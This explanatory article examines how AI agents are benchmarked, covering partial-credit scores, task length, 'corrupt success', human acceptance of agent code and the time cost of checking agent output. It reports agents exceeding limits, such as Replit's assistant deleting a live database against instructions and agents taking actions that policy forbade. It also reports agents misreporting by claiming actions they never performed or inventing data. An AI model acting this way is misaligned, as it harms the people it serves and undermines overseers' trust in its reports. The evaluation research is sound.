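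To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a run how confident it was. Average confidence matches success rate better in recent models than in older ones. Models have also become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at it. That ability matters to anyone deciding which results to check.

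### What happens as tasks get longer

*Beyond pass@1* compares success rates and partial scores on tasks of different lengths. It covers 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, for 23,392 completed runs. Its partial score, the Graceful Degradation Score, is a weighted subtask completion rate:

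score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Kx_K

Here xᵢ is 1 if the agent completed subtask i and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. In one software task, an agent earns 0.25 for finding out why a program makes too many database queries, 0.35 for a fix that reduces them, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

The average scores for the ten models, using the simpler agent software, were:

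| Type of task | Under 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores halved, while document scores hardly changed. Some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person equally long. Human time therefore overstates how long those document tasks are for an agent.

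The rankings also changed with task length, though less than the paper suggests. It reports that GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest, but a second table of the same success rates ranks the model fourth at every length. Even in the first table, the top four models are within two points of each other on the short tasks. The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B, which scored about the same on the shortest tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%. On the longest, Llama led by 54.5% to 34.3%, a gap that their short-task scores gave no reason to expect.

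GLM-4.5 Air is an example of how a mean can hide large differences between runs. Its average partial score on the longest tasks was 0.73, but a quarter of its runs ended before it had completed the first subtask. If those runs scored zero, the rest must have averaged about 0.97. Most runs therefore completed either nearly everything or nothing, and very few scored near 0.73.

*Beyond pass@1* defines pass^k, but its results tables contain success rates and partial scores instead. It ranks reliability by success rate on the longest tasks, so the drop in scores on longer tasks shows that those tasks are harder but doesn't directly measure consistency.

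The paper also tracks how much more results vary between long tasks than between short ones, and it treats a large increase as a sign of a capable model. Most of that increase follows from the success rates alone. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is small when p is near 1 and largest when p is one half. GLM-4.5 Air's success rate was 90.7% on the two shorter groups of tasks and 72.7% on the two longer ones, so the variance should grow by a factor of 2.35, close to the 2.37 the paper measured.

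### Nearly finished and no use

Partial credit rests on the assumption that a partly finished task has some value. In WebArena-Pro, 59.2% of the coding agents' failed runs earned partial credit. Kerboua and colleagues describe several of the failures. In one, Kimi 3.1 Pro prepared a sales order but never saved it. In another, GPT 6.1 Sol had to put six files in an online folder. It wrote all six on its own machine but didn't get them all into the folder, and it reported in its closing message that one was still missing.

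Those two failures would have taken a person very different amounts of time to fix. The files already existed, and the agent had said what was wrong, so a colleague could probably have finished in a few minutes. Whoever took over the sales order would first have had to notice that it wasn't saved, then check where the order and contact details came from. A partial score counts the completed items but doesn't measure the effort needed to complete the rest.

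A higher step limit would help only some of the failed runs. Of the 633 failures, 92 (14.5%) reached the limit of 50 steps. The share was 20% for Kimi and 3.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, so nearly all of Opus's failed runs ended because it stopped on its own. In one case, it concluded that a page called "my summer vacation" didn't exist and stopped, although the other four agents found the page and published it as asked.

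In the business-support tasks, Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Such failures are harder to catch because they look like successes. For example, an agent can call the right tool correctly and still update the wrong customer's record. A benchmark that gives credit for each valid call will award points for that update, even though somebody now has to find and reverse it and the company would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

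### Right result, wrong route

A run can also pass every check on the final state and still be unacceptable. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge the full conversations. A success still counted only if the agent followed the company's policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered direct questions.

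Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. The results for the retail tasks were:

| Model | Success rate | Success rate without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Mistral beat Kimi on plain success and lost to it once violations counted.

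The violations vary greatly in seriousness. In the airline tasks, Mistral's most common fault was getting data wrong, for example by inventing flight details or miscalculating refunds. Kimi mostly misstated the rules. GPT-5's most common fault was taking actions that the policy forbade, and it also often promised to do something but never made the tool call. Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any of these faults, so their figures measure how often runs went wrong but not how much harm the faults would have done. Some policy violations do no damage, such as using a tool and replying in the same turn, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in every conversation of an earlier study.

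GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the three agents, which is a concern. The researchers themselves read all 131 runs labeled corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the labels. That review could only catch runs wrongly labeled as corrupt. Any violations that the judge missed would make the true share of corrupt successes higher.

They also found successes that were pure luck. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, which stopped the agent from carrying it out. If the correct result was to leave the records unchanged, the agent passed.

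Adding a rule to the list of subtasks doesn't solve the problem, because one item among many barely affects the total. Suppose a refund task has 20 items and one of them is "issued no refund that the policy forbids". An agent that fails only that item scores 95%. A more careful agent that completes 16 items and then stops to ask for authorisation scores 80%, even though the company would prefer it.

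*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. It recommends measuring the whole run, not only the final result, because reliability depends on how an agent acts throughout a task. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database after being told not to. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still get an excellent average. In their own tests on τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation.

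### Whether anyone would accept the work

Most automatic checks test whether something works, but the people who receive the work usually want more than that. In August 2025, METR compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from established open-source projects, all attempted by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of the passing code ready to merge because it lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was poorly written. They estimated that an experienced developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix each piece, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken.

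The comparison covers only eighteen tasks and an old model. It is still useful because it gives the same work scores of 38% and zero, then measures the gap in minutes. By that measure, the agent's passing work was quite valuable, even though nobody would have accepted it as it stood.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. A project counts as accepted only if the result is at least as good as the professional's, and agents get no credit for completing parts of it. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap between the work agents produce and work a client would accept is closing quickly.

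Because the test is strict, the index gives a failed project zero whether it needs one small correction or a complete restart. A client who has an editor on hand would want to know which.

### Good manners and finished work

Some benchmarks score how an agent works as well as the result. A process rubric might reward an agent for asking a sensible question or using few tools. These qualities sometimes go with success, but the link can be weak.

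In ToolTurns, an assistant handles three related requests in a conversation. Gholami and colleagues scored nine models on it, both by requests resolved and by a judge model's ratings of each conversation. The combined rating gave 30% of the weight to correctness, 20% each to consistency, relevance and efficiency, and 10% to adaptability. The correlation between the two rankings of the models was only 0.23.

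With nine models, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The results for individual models are better evidence, since each model had 2,620 conversations. GPT-5.4-mini came first on conversation quality but resolved 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. GLM-5.2 resolved 67.9%, the second-highest share, and came seventh on quality.

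GPT-5.4-mini made fewer tool calls than any other model, about 3.6 per conversation, which helped its efficiency score. In one conversation it earned 0.925 out of 1 for quality but resolved none of the three requests. Its correctness rating was almost as high as that of Claude Opus 4.8 (0.861 against 0.866), although Opus's resolution rate was 13 points higher. The correctness rating measures how well the answer matches what the tools returned, so an agent that accurately reports finding nothing can presumably score well and still leave the user without an answer.

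Human raters agreed with the judge less on quality (0.53) than on success (0.68), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the mismatch between the two rankings could therefore be noise in the quality scores.

Process rubrics are still useful for working out why an agent failed, or for comparing two agents that resolve the same number of requests, but they are a poor substitute for checking whether an agent resolved the requests.

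### When partial work is worth having

People hand each other unfinished work all the time, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that agents can do the same when they assist a person. A programmer reads an assistant's suggestion before using it, so a bad one is usually just annoying. Coding assistants spread widely while they were still quite unreliable. In the researchers' example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable running on its own.

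Whether a person gains anything depends mostly on time. Suppose somebody checks every result and then repairs the failures:

average time with the agent = C + (1 − s) × F

C is the time to check one result, s is the agent's success rate and F is the average time to repair or finish a failed one. The agent saves time only if this total is less than the time the person would take to do the task alone. For a task that takes a person 60 minutes and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time:

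| Situation | Time to check | Time to finish a failed run | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, easy to finish | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Hard to check, easy to finish | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Hard to check, and failures have to be undone | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 66 minutes |

All three agents could have the same subtask completion rate. In the last case, the person would have been quicker without any help.

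People have to spend time checking successful runs too, because they don't know in advance which ones succeeded. An agent that flags its own failures is therefore much more useful, since people can concentrate on those runs. GPT 6.1 Sol's note about the missing file is a small example.

Partial work has value when a person can check it much faster than they could do it and when the agent's mistakes are easy to reverse. A draft report usually meets both conditions, but a batch of payments to the wrong suppliers is hard to reverse and not much faster to check than to make.

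To show that a subtask score measures how useful an agent's output is, researchers would need to time people. They could randomly assign people to start from the agent's output or from scratch, hold both groups to the same standard of finished work, and compare the total times. The sample would have to include the agent's successes and its worst failures, since real users get both. If runs that scored 80% took much less time to finish than runs that scored 40%, the score would be a fair guide to usefulness. If they took about the same time, the benchmark's designers would have reason to change the weights. METR's figure of 20 to 30 minutes is a start, but reviewers estimated it, and only for code that had passed the tests.

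The other good argument for subtask scores is that they show where a person should step in. *Beyond pass@1* recommends splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. It estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on the longest tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest.

That estimate treats finishing the whole task as no harder than finishing one piece. If a long task splits into four independent pieces and the agent has a 92.9% chance of completing each, it finishes all four only 74.5% of the time (0.929⁴), which is worse than leaving the task whole. The benefit of splitting comes from having someone check the work after each piece. If that person catches every failure and the agent retries each failed piece once, with the same chance of success, each piece succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole task 98%. The comparison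 should also include the time the person spends checking the work four times instead of once.
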